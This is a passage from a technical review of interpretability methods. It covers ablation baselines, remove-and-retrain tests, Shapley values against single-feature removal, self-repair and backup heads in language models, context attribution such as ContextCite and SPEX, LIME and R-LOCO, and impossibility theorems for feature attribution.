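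With zero as the replacement and the error as the output, this is Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut. They then replaced the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task in Qwen2.5-32B and measured how many points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks of the same kind:

| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
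| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three replacements support the main finding that a task's top neurons matter more to similar tasks than to other kinds. But the same formal-reasoning neurons can appear to contribute 33 points or 6, depending on the replacement, and neither zero nor the average is consistently more damaging. Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual activities do the most damage because they push the model toward the wrong answer. The way the neurons were selected probably adds to this, because the formula picked the ones whose counterfactual replacement should have the largest effect.

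The ranking of attribution methods can depend on what replaces a unit's activation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input, but not nearly as well when it used zeros.

There is still a case for zeroing. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, replacing heads with their averages often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, so the study used zeros. It interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely, not as a measure of how much they contributed to the answers.

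### Removing pixels and training again

Image models have the same problem with their inputs. To test whether a method finds the important pixels, researchers used to gray out the pixels with the highest scores and see how far accuracy fell. But a model that wasn't trained on images with gray holes may fail even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

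1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method in question.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The further it falls, the better the method.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68 percent. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with gray, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. The images therefore still held enough information to avoid most of the drop. The retrained network was accustomed to gray pixels, and it could also learn to use details that the original had ignored.

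As with LOCO, retraining means the test no longer measures only what the original model relied on. Retraining changed the result in a check on artificial data, where only four of 16 features carried the signal and a deliberately wrong ranking put the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked features quickly lowered accuracy, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until removal reached the four informative features.

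Hooker and colleagues see this as proof that retraining exposes a bad ranking. But all 16 features contained the same source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. A model that does this depends on those 12 features, although a new model can work without them. The ranking was wrong about where the signal was, but partly right about which features the original model used.

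Three common, related methods did worse than random scores on all three image collections. The simplest of them scores a pixel by how much a slight change to it would change the output. Two other methods did far better than random. They add noise to an image 15 times, calculate the scores each time, and combine them by averaging their squares or taking their variance.

A method can do worse than random because the retrained network can learn from the locations of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out this weakness early on. For example, if a method grays out the outline of a bird, the gray area still has the shape of a bird, so the method gets a bad score even though it found the right pixels.

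Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method's score can also improve without any added information about the network. They blurred the maps of pixel scores before removing any pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add such information, but it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a later version of the test meant to reduce such side effects, blurring improved the average result in 78 of 81.

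The reason seems to be the shape of the holes. Song and colleagues compared removing random single pixels from photographs of birds with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither kind of removal uses information about the network. With 90 percent of the image gone, retrained networks were 62 percent accurate with scattered holes and 5 percent accurate with a rectangle. The pixels around a small hole usually reveal what was there, but a large hole can hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from making larger holes rather than describing the network more accurately.

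## Two features that each suffice: removing one input at a time from one prediction

Redundancy lets a network tolerate small holes in a photograph, but it can also mislead an analyst who explains a single prediction by removing one feature at a time. If either of two features is enough to produce the result, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant.

Unlike the global scores, one-at-a-time removal is local from the start. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed a version for any type of classifier in 2008. In the form that Štrumbelj and Kononenko give it,

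contribution of i = f(x) − average of f(x with other values in place of feature i)

On the warm, dry day in the bicycle example, this gives 2,000 rentals for warmth and 1,500 for dryness. Both scores include the interaction, so they add up to 3,500, although the prediction is only 3,000 above the overall average.

Researchers soon applied the same idea to images and text. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a gray square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct label at each position, a technique called occlusion. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object, such as the face of a Pomeranian, so the network was relying at least partly on the object. In 2016, Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky erased words from a text and measured how much less likely the correct label became. They also searched for the smallest set of words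 that would reverse the model's decision if erased together.

### OR and AND

Suppose an alarm is connected to two smoke detectors, and both have detected smoke. The output is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. With OR wiring, either detector alone can set off the alarm, while AND wiring requires both. We remove a detector's signal by setting it to zero.

With OR wiring, the alarm still sounds if we remove just one signal, so both detectors score 0 even though the output is 1. With AND wiring, removing either signal silences the alarm, so both score 1 and the scores add up to 2. The table also includes a device whose output is the average of the two signals.

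| Function | Output with both signals | With one removed | With both removed | Score of each by single removal | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Single removal goes wrong because it tests each feature only with all the others present. In OR, a signal makes a difference only when the other is absent, so neither gets any credit. In AND, a signal makes a difference only when the other is present, so each gets full credit for a result that required both. The Shapley value averages over both cases, with the other signal present and with it absent. A signal contributes 1 if it is added first in OR or second in AND, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is one half in both functions.

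The Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they are the same for all three functions. A technician who wants to silence the alarm needs to know which function it is, because disconnecting one detector is enough with AND wiring but not with OR wiring. Single removal shows this difference. With OR wiring it gives each detector a score of 0, which is correct in that the alarm would still have sounded without that detector, but would be wrong if read as saying that the detector did not contribute to the alarm.

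The interaction between the two signals distinguishes OR from AND. It is their joint effect minus the sum of their individual effects, which is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for OR and 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 for AND. A Shapley value adds half of this interaction to each feature's individual effect, so for a redundant pair it combines individual effects and overlap into one number.

The values do change if we replace a missing signal with an average instead of zero. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) calculates them for "1 OR 1", with 0 and 1 equally likely for an unknown input. The expected result is 3/4 if both inputs are unknown and 1 if at least one is known, so the two inputs share 1/4 and get 1/8 each. The same calculation for "1 AND 1" starts from 1/4 and gives each input 3/8.

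The Shapley values now differ between OR and AND only because a result of 1 is more common for OR. If each input has a 20 percent chance of being 1 for OR and a 60 percent chance for AND, each function has a 36 percent chance of returning 1, and every Shapley value is 0.32.

### From single removals to all subsets

Testing pairs of features as well would not solve the problem in general. If three features each suffice, the output stays the same when any two are missing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore decided to examine every subset of the features.

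In their first version, from 2009, they trained a new model on each subset of the features and compared its prediction for the case with that of a model trained without features. With 20 features, this takes more than a million models. It also requires the training data, and the result depends on how the learning algorithm behaves on each subset.

In 2010 they kept the original model and averaged its predictions over the possible values of the missing features. For every subset of features, they defined an interaction as the part of the subset's joint effect that its smaller subsets don't account for, and they divided each interaction equally among its features. They proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values.

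This version needs no retraining but is even more expensive to compute exactly, because each subset requires an average over all combinations of the missing values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by sampling. To estimate the contribution of feature i, their algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random comparison case.
2. Build a mixed case. Features that come before i in the order take their values from the case to be explained, and features that come after i take theirs from the comparison case.
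3. Predict the outcome of the mixed case twice, once with the value of i from the case to be explained and once with the value from the comparison case. Record the difference.
4. Repeat many times and average the differences.

For "1 OR 1", the difference is 1 if i comes first in the order and the comparison case has 0 for both inputs, and 0 otherwise. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the average difference is 1/8, which matches the exact answer above.

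The number of samples each feature needs depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of features. Even in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to put 99 percent of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the method on 23 datasets with eight types of model. Where they could calculate the exact values, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop. The main exception was a 279-feature dataset on irregular heartbeats, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour.

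In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko made the sampling more efficient by taking more samples for features whose differences vary more. They also showed what single removal misses, using an artificial dataset in which the correct class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth feature is 1. For a case that meets both conditions, changing any one feature left a neural network's prediction the same, so single removal would give every feature a score of 0. The Shapley values correctly attributed the prediction to all three relevant features. For a simpler model that treats the features as unrelated, they attributed a similar prediction to the fifth feature alone.

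Another dataset contained two identical copies of each of two useful features. The values showed that a neural network used both copies of each feature, while a group of decision trees used only one.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested whether such contributions help people by giving 122 computer science students two sets of examples. The students used pencil and paper to work out what a model was doing and predict its output for four new cases. One model predicted how often crickets chirp, and the other how many insects a poison kills. Only the second set included each feature's contribution. For instance, a temperature of 12 degrees lowered the predicted number of chirps by 60, while humidity contributed nothing. The students predicted significantly better with the contributions, including in the groups whose second task was different from their first.

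The experiment supports showing people contributions but provides little evidence for the Shapley formula. Participants always worked without the contributions first, so practice may have helped, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this unlikely for such short and simple tasks. The experiment also compared the contributions only with no explanation. The number of chirps was a linear function of temperature, and for linear functions removing one input at a time gives the same contributions as the Shapley value. A task based on OR would have tested the difference between the two methods.

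### Saturation in neural networks

Neural networks often contain something like OR, because many units stop responding once their input passes a certain level. Engineers call this saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a small network whose calculation amounts to

h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2)

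y = 1 − h

If both inputs are 1, the output y is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves h at 0 and y at 1, so removing one input at a time gives each a score of 0.

Methods based on slopes, such as Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut, fail for the same reason. The slope is zero whenever the inputs add up to more than 1.

DeepLIFT, a method developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input, such as a blank image. It then works backward through the network, dividing each unit's change among the inputs that caused it. In the example, with zeros as the reference, the sum 1 − i1 − i2 falls from 1 to −1, and each input accounts for half of this change. The unit h falls from 1 to 0, so each input contributes −1/2 to the change in h and therefore +1/2 to the change in y. The contributions to y are the Shapley values for OR. DeepLIFT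 finds them in a single backward pass, whereas removal requires a separate run for every input.

The simplest version of DeepLIFT handles AND poorly. Taking the smaller of two inputs is a continuous counterpart of AND, and a network can compute it as i1 − max(0, i1 − i2). For inputs of 3 and 1, the output is 1. The simple rule credits i1 with 3 − 3 = 0 and i2 with 1, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately and averages over the order in which they are added. It gives each input 1/2, which is again the Shapley value.

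### Language models that compensate for a missing part

Redundancy also affects ablation inside language models. These models compute a score for each possible next word, called a logit, by adding the outputs of their layers. Researchers can therefore measure a layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the predicted word's logit. One would expect ablating the layer to lower that logit by at least this much, since later layers also use its output.

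McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output for a different prompt. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

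One theory was that models learn to compensate for missing parts because engineers randomly switch parts off during training. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without this technique.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as

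self-repair = change in the logit of the correct word − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes removing a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct word. An average rate of repair therefore can't correct the ablation score for one prediction.

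Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than backup parts. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the sum of all its layers' outputs by the size of that sum. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others makes the sum smaller, so the division amplifies the remaining outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. The amplification can be especially strong when researchers replace a head's output with zeros.

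Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This ablation score correctly measures the head's net effect in the normal model, although the head's direct effect is 1. In OR, by contrast, the score would be 0 for a feature that can produce the whole output by itself.

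The neurons that compensate also differ between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the words where a late block of neurons compensated most.

### Finding the backups

Researchers have to remove parts together to find those that matter only when others are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences. The hand-traced circuit for this task includes three main heads, which supply the correct name, and eight backup heads. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name was 2.57 higher than that of the other name. Removing the three main heads changed this lead by only 0.28. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

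Their method scores every other head by how much its importance grows once the main heads are gone:

growth of head u = size of u's effect with the main heads removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

With the first input as the main part, the growth for the second input is 1 − 0 = 1 for OR and 0 − 1 = −1 for AND. For an irrelevant input, it is 0. Removing only one input from the intact model gives a score of 0 to both the second input of OR and an irrelevant input. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on measurements of each part in the intact model can always distinguish a fully inactive backup from an irrelevant part.

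In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head had a higher growth score than a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best of the tested scores that use only the intact model reached 67 percent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the growth score's figure dropped from 94 to 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads rather than to damage in general. An analyst therefore has to know the main heads before the method can find their backups.

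In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether the compensating parts are inactive beforehand. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They changed this signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, instead of removing it completely.

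Of the 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded almost in proportion to the change. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Fifty-two of the 68 were what they call counterweights, which oppose the signal more strongly as it grows. When an experimenter removes the signal, that opposition stops, which looks like repair. The other 16 reinforced the signal. The proportions may differ among other parts of the models, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts that write words related to truth or falsehood.

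They also tested ten heads in the Mary and John circuit, and seven followed the same rule, all as counterweights. This is evidence that those heads, at least, are not simply spare parts that become active only when another part fails. Removing one part at a time can still give misleading results, because a counterweight's influence also depends on whether the part it opposes is present.

### Removing many parts of a prompt together

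Users of language models often want to know which part of a prompt led to an answer. Suppose a model is asked for the date of an event and given several news articles, two of which state it. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so removing one article at a time suggests that the model used neither.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once. Their method works as follows:

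1. Delete a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half, and record how likely the model now is to give its original answer.
2. Repeat this for other random selections.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the likelihood of the answer, on a logit scale, from which sentences were present. A penalty sets the weights of unimportant sentences to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

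Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so the method needs few runs. For a question about the weather in Antarctica with a 98-sentence context, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and a linear model described their effects well because they were additive.

The scores identify what caused an answer, which may not be what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the scores to help check answers and to detect malicious text hidden in a prompt. They also note that removing one sentence at a time is by definition the best way to find the single sentence whose removal lowers the answer's probability the most. The method's weakness appears only when several sentences matter together.

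A linear fit is less suitable when information is repeated. Suppose two sentences each suffice for an answer, and we score the output as 0 or 1 instead of using the logit scale. The fit then gives each sentence a weight of 1/2. This is much better than the 0 each gets when we remove one sentence at a time, but two sentences that are both necessary also get 1/2 each, so the weights don't distinguish the two cases. These weights are the Banzhaf values that Karczmarz and colleagues recommended for tree models.

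The weights shrink quickly as a fact is repeated more often. If five sentences contain the same fact, each makes a difference only when the other four are all missing, which happens in one of 16 random selections. Each sentence therefore gets a weight of 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5. The penalty on small weights may then remove all five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore estimate interactions as well. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where scores for single words wrongly make "never" and "fails" look positive in themselves. SPEX credits the pair. It writes the output as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups. If u is +1 for an input that stays and −1 for one that is removed, the two functions from the alarm become

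OR = 3/4 + u1/4 + u2/4 − u1·u2/4

AND = 1/4 + u1/4 + u2/4 + u1·u2/4

The terms for the single inputs are the same, but the last term has a different sign. A negative sign means the inputs are redundant, and a positive sign means they need each other. The Shapley values don't include this information.

A prompt with 1,000 parts has 2^1,000 possible terms, but usually only a few are large. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from noisy radio signals, to choose which parts to delete, so the pattern of changes in the output reveals which terms are large. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, it predicted the effect of random deletions up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input separately. On questions that require facts from several articles, the interactions it found matched the sentences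 people had marked as necessary.

The main drawback of SPEX is the number of model runs it needs, roughly 25,000 for a prompt with 100 parts under the settings in its experiments. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces this number by training boosted trees to imitate the model's response to deletions, then reading the interactions from the trees. In a test with about 5,300 runs for a prompt of that length, jointly removing the inputs ProxySPEX selected changed the output significantly more than removing those selected by a linear fit. With the same number of runs, SPEX did better than the linear fit only on film reviews.

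## A function that switches between features: where local methods fail too

Shapley values give each of two redundant features half the credit, where removing one feature at a time gives them none. But they can also give credit to features that a model did not use for the case in question. Amoukou and Brunel demonstrate this with a function that switches between two pairs of features:

f = x1 + x2 if x6 is negative or zero

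f = x3 + x4 if x6 is positive

The six features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The function never uses x5, and x6 only decides which pair counts.

A global score cannot describe this behavior. LOCO, the rise in error from leaving a feature out of the model, is 1/6 for each of x1 to x4 and 1/3 for x6. Leaving out x1 raises the squared error by an average of 1/3 when x6 is negative and by 0 when x6 is positive, so the score of 1/6 is wrong in both cases.

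### Credit for unused features

In a case with x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.1, x3 = 0.9, x4 = 0.8 and x6 = −0.5, the switch is negative, so the output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The output would be the same with any other values of x3 and x4.

To find the Shapley values, we reveal the features one at a time and track the average prediction, which starts at 0. The amount x1 adds depends only on whether we already know the switch. If we do, we know the function uses x1, so revealing x1 adds 0.2. If we don't, there is a 50 percent chance that the function uses x1, so revealing it adds 0.1. The switch comes before x1 in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of x1 is the average of the two amounts, 0.15.

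Revealing x3 adds nothing if we already know that the switch is negative. If we don't know the switch, it adds half of 0.9, or 0.45. x3 gets the average of the two, 0.225. The same reasoning gives 0.075 for x2, 0.2 for x4 and 0.15 for the other feature besides the switch. These four values add up to 0.65, and since all the values must add up to 0.3, the switch gets −0.35.

The unused features x3 and x4 therefore get more credit than x1 and x2, which produced the output. In general, a used feature gets three quarters of its value and an unused one gets a quarter, so an unused feature ranks higher whenever its value is more than three times the used feature's value. This case is extreme, because if we draw cases at random and ignore the switch, both unused features outrank both used ones in only 1 case in 54. But at least one unused feature is among the top two in 39 percent of cases.

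The features are independent and the calculation is exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error causes this problem. Amoukou and Brunel prove more generally that if a function consists of linear pieces, each covering a box-shaped region, a feature's Shapley value can depend on its coefficients in regions that do not contain the case.

Similar results exist for models that predict categories. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can get zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous outputs.

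### The question these values answer

A defender of Shapley values can reply that 0.225 correctly answers a different question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the values as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. Someone who learns that x3 is 0.9 without knowing the switch should expect an output of 0.45 instead of 0. If they then learn that the switch is negative, they lose this reason to expect a high output. The −0.35 for the switch also reflects a real effect, since the output would have been 1.7 with a positive switch.

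This defense is sound, but few people who ask which features produced an output mean that question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* also objects that the average may be an odd thing to compare with, because it may not be the output of any possible case.

An analyst can change the comparison by averaging only over cases where the switch is negative. The function is then x1 + x2, and the Shapley values are 0.2 for x1, 0.1 for x2 and 0 for everything else. But the analyst must already know that x6 is a switch and where it flips.

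### LIME: a linear model of the neighborhood

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, tries to avoid distant cases by giving nearby ones more weight. It generates artificial cases, records the model's prediction for each, and weights them by how close they are to the case in question. It then fits a linear model g to the predictions by minimizing

Σ weight(x′) · [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + penalty for a complex g

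where the sum runs over the artificial cases x′. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The result depends on the size of the neighborhood. Let p be the weighted share of artificial cases with a negative switch. For the switching function, an exact fit without the penalty gives x1 and x2 a coefficient of p, and x3 and x4 a coefficient of 1 − p. The explanation is correct in a very small neighborhood, where p is 1, but in a very large one p approaches one half and all four features look equally important.

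The right neighborhood size is hard to know for a real model. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features. When they halved the width of LIME's neighborhood, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME can also give different explanations for the same patient when it draws a different random sample.

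### Regional LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, looks for groups of cases in which the same features matter, and calculates LOCO separately for each group:

1. Train one model with all the features, and one more without each feature in turn.
2. For every case, record how much the error on that case rises when each feature is left out. This gives the case a list of scores, one per feature.
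3. Group the cases with similar lists, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Average the lists within each group.
5. Assign a new case to the group whose members have the most similar feature values, and give it that group's averages.

For the case above, the best prediction without x1 is 0.1, so leaving out x1 gives a squared error of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. Leaving out x2 gives 0.01, and leaving out x3, x4 or x5 gives 0. Without the switch, the best prediction is halfway between 0.3 and 1.7, which gives an error of 0.49. All cases with a negative switch have zeros for x3 and x4, so the clustering algorithm can group them together. The group's averages are 1/3 for x1, x2 and x6, and 0 for the other features.

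These scores correctly leave out x3 and x4, but they have no sign and are the same for every case in the group. R-LOCO therefore shows which features matter for cases like this one, but not how much each contributed to this output or in which direction.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on the switching function and two harder ones. The second function switches between two sets of three features and includes a square and a square root. The third has two switches, each of which chooses between two products of features. The researchers ignored the switches and checked what share of the features used in each case were among the top-ranked ones:

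| Method | Switching function | With squares and roots | With two switches and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with the true groups given | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The figure of 0.41 for SHAP is much worse than the formula implies for the switching function, where exact Shapley values would place 80 percent of the used features in the top two on average. It must therefore partly reflect how the test was run, and is not the error rate of exact Shapley values. R-LOCO would still do better than 80 percent.

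The hard part of using R-LOCO is finding the groups. On the third function, it was nearly perfect when given the true groups, but scored between 0.57 and 0.68 with seven other clustering settings. This is only modestly better than the 0.50 of a global score that treats every case alike. The test functions also suit the method, because they change abruptly between regions and every case within a region uses the same features.

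Grouping cases by their lists of scores works better than grouping them by their feature values. On the switching function, grouping by feature values lowered the result from 0.97 to 0.89. When Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict the groups based on scores, it split first on whether x6 was positive. The tree for the groups based on feature values split first on x5, which the function never uses.

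They then trained XGBoost on two real datasets, about diabetes and California housing. For each case, they set the features with the highest scores to zero and measured the rise in error. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at finding the three most important features, but the method from *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) was slightly better beyond those three. R-LOCO was also best at identifying features that could be removed with little effect.

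This evidence is weaker than the results on the artificial functions because nobody knows which features the real models used for each case. Zero can also be an unrealistic value for a feature, and a test based on error favors R-LOCO over SHAP, which measures changes in the output.

Amoukou and Brunel also describe a function for which their method cannot find the groups. Its output is x2 when x1 is positive or zero, and −x2 when x1 is negative. With either feature missing, the best prediction is 0, so both features always get a score of x2² in both groups. The averages are still correct as measures of error, but they don't show that raising x2 raises the output in one group and lowers it in the other. The researchers suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each list to distinguish the two groups.

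### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The switching function is a single example, chosen to make local methods fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about all methods that are both complete and linear.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up each feature's effects along a straight line from a comparison input to the actual one.

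The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves by at most a distance δ from its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- Some of the comparison cases have values of the feature outside this interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behavior inside the interval, it must include the models that follow this behavior there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

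Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behavior inside the interval and any number, some model in the class behaves in exactly that way while every complete and linear method gives the feature that number as its score. A score of +5 is therefore compatible with an output that rises with the feature, falls with it or does not change.

The switching function shows how this can happen. If we replace x3 + x4 with 10·x3 + x4 in the branch for positive switches, the function stays the same for cases with a negative switch, but the Shapley value of x3 in our case rises from 0.225 to 2.25. With −10·x3, it becomes −2.25. The score depends on what the model does far from our case, and by the theorem, this dependence can outweigh anything the model does near it.

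It follows that a user who sees only the scores has no guaranteed way to tell two local behaviors apart. Let the sensitivity of a test be the probability that it detects a behavior when it is present, and the specificity the probability that it reports no detection when the alternative behavior is present. For any test based only on the scores from a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

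where both are measured for the worst model in the class. A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for each.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, often presented as reasons to trust a method, do not justify conclusions about what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Because the result is for the worst model, it does not show that SHAP is useless for typical models, and SHAP's scores are reliable for linear models. The theorem also does not support the summary in Sarpong and Commey's survey, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

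Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a less extreme family of models with one feature, f = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. Under their conditions on the comparison cases, the score had the opposite sign to the true slope for 25 to 50 percent of the models.

They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In each case, they used the methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain slope of the output sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but also often failed. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

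Unlike SHAP, the plain slope is guaranteed to show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, because it depends only on the model's behavior at the point being explained. It does not measure the effect of larger changes, such as one that flips a switch.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. If there is a limit L on how fast the output can change, n random trials detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

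1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

and never report an effect where there is none. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect 92 percent of the time. But the number grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90 percent.

In our case, this procedure would show that changing x3 leaves the output at 0.3. It would miss redundancy like that of the two smoke detectors.

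### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Local methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace such disagreements to two choices: how a method divides interactions between features, and whether it takes correlations into account when it replaces missing values. They prove that if two methods match on one of these choices, any difference between their scores comes from the other.

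The features in the switching function are independent, so only interactions can cause disagreement. Three common rules give the following scores for our case:

| Feature | Effect when revealed first | Effect when removed from the full case | Shapley value | All three rules, comparing only with negative switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
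| x3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| x6 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |

The first rule leaves out interactions and the second includes them completely. The Shapley value is halfway between the two because every interaction here is between the switch and one other feature. Removing one feature at a time, which failed for the smoke detectors, correctly assigns zero to x3 and x4. Within the group of cases with a negative switch, no interactions remain, so the three rules agree.

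Herbinger and colleagues use this fact to find regions by splitting the data with a small decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the disagreement between two explanation methods. On hourly bicycle rentals, the tree separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. With trees three levels deep, the disagreement due to interactions in individual predictions fell to 3 or 4 percent of its original size. The disagreement due to correlations fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the model and the scores compared.

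Agreement within a region is evidence that the model is simple there. The method works best when effects change abruptly, because a gradual change can require so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

LIME also differs from SHAP in that its scores need not add up to a fixed total, because its linear model has a constant term that can absorb a change in the overall level. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted numerical values into ranges and measured how the explanations changed. Changes in the SHAP value of age correlated with changes in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. This fits the difference in definition, but LIME's scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run, which could have hidden a real relation.

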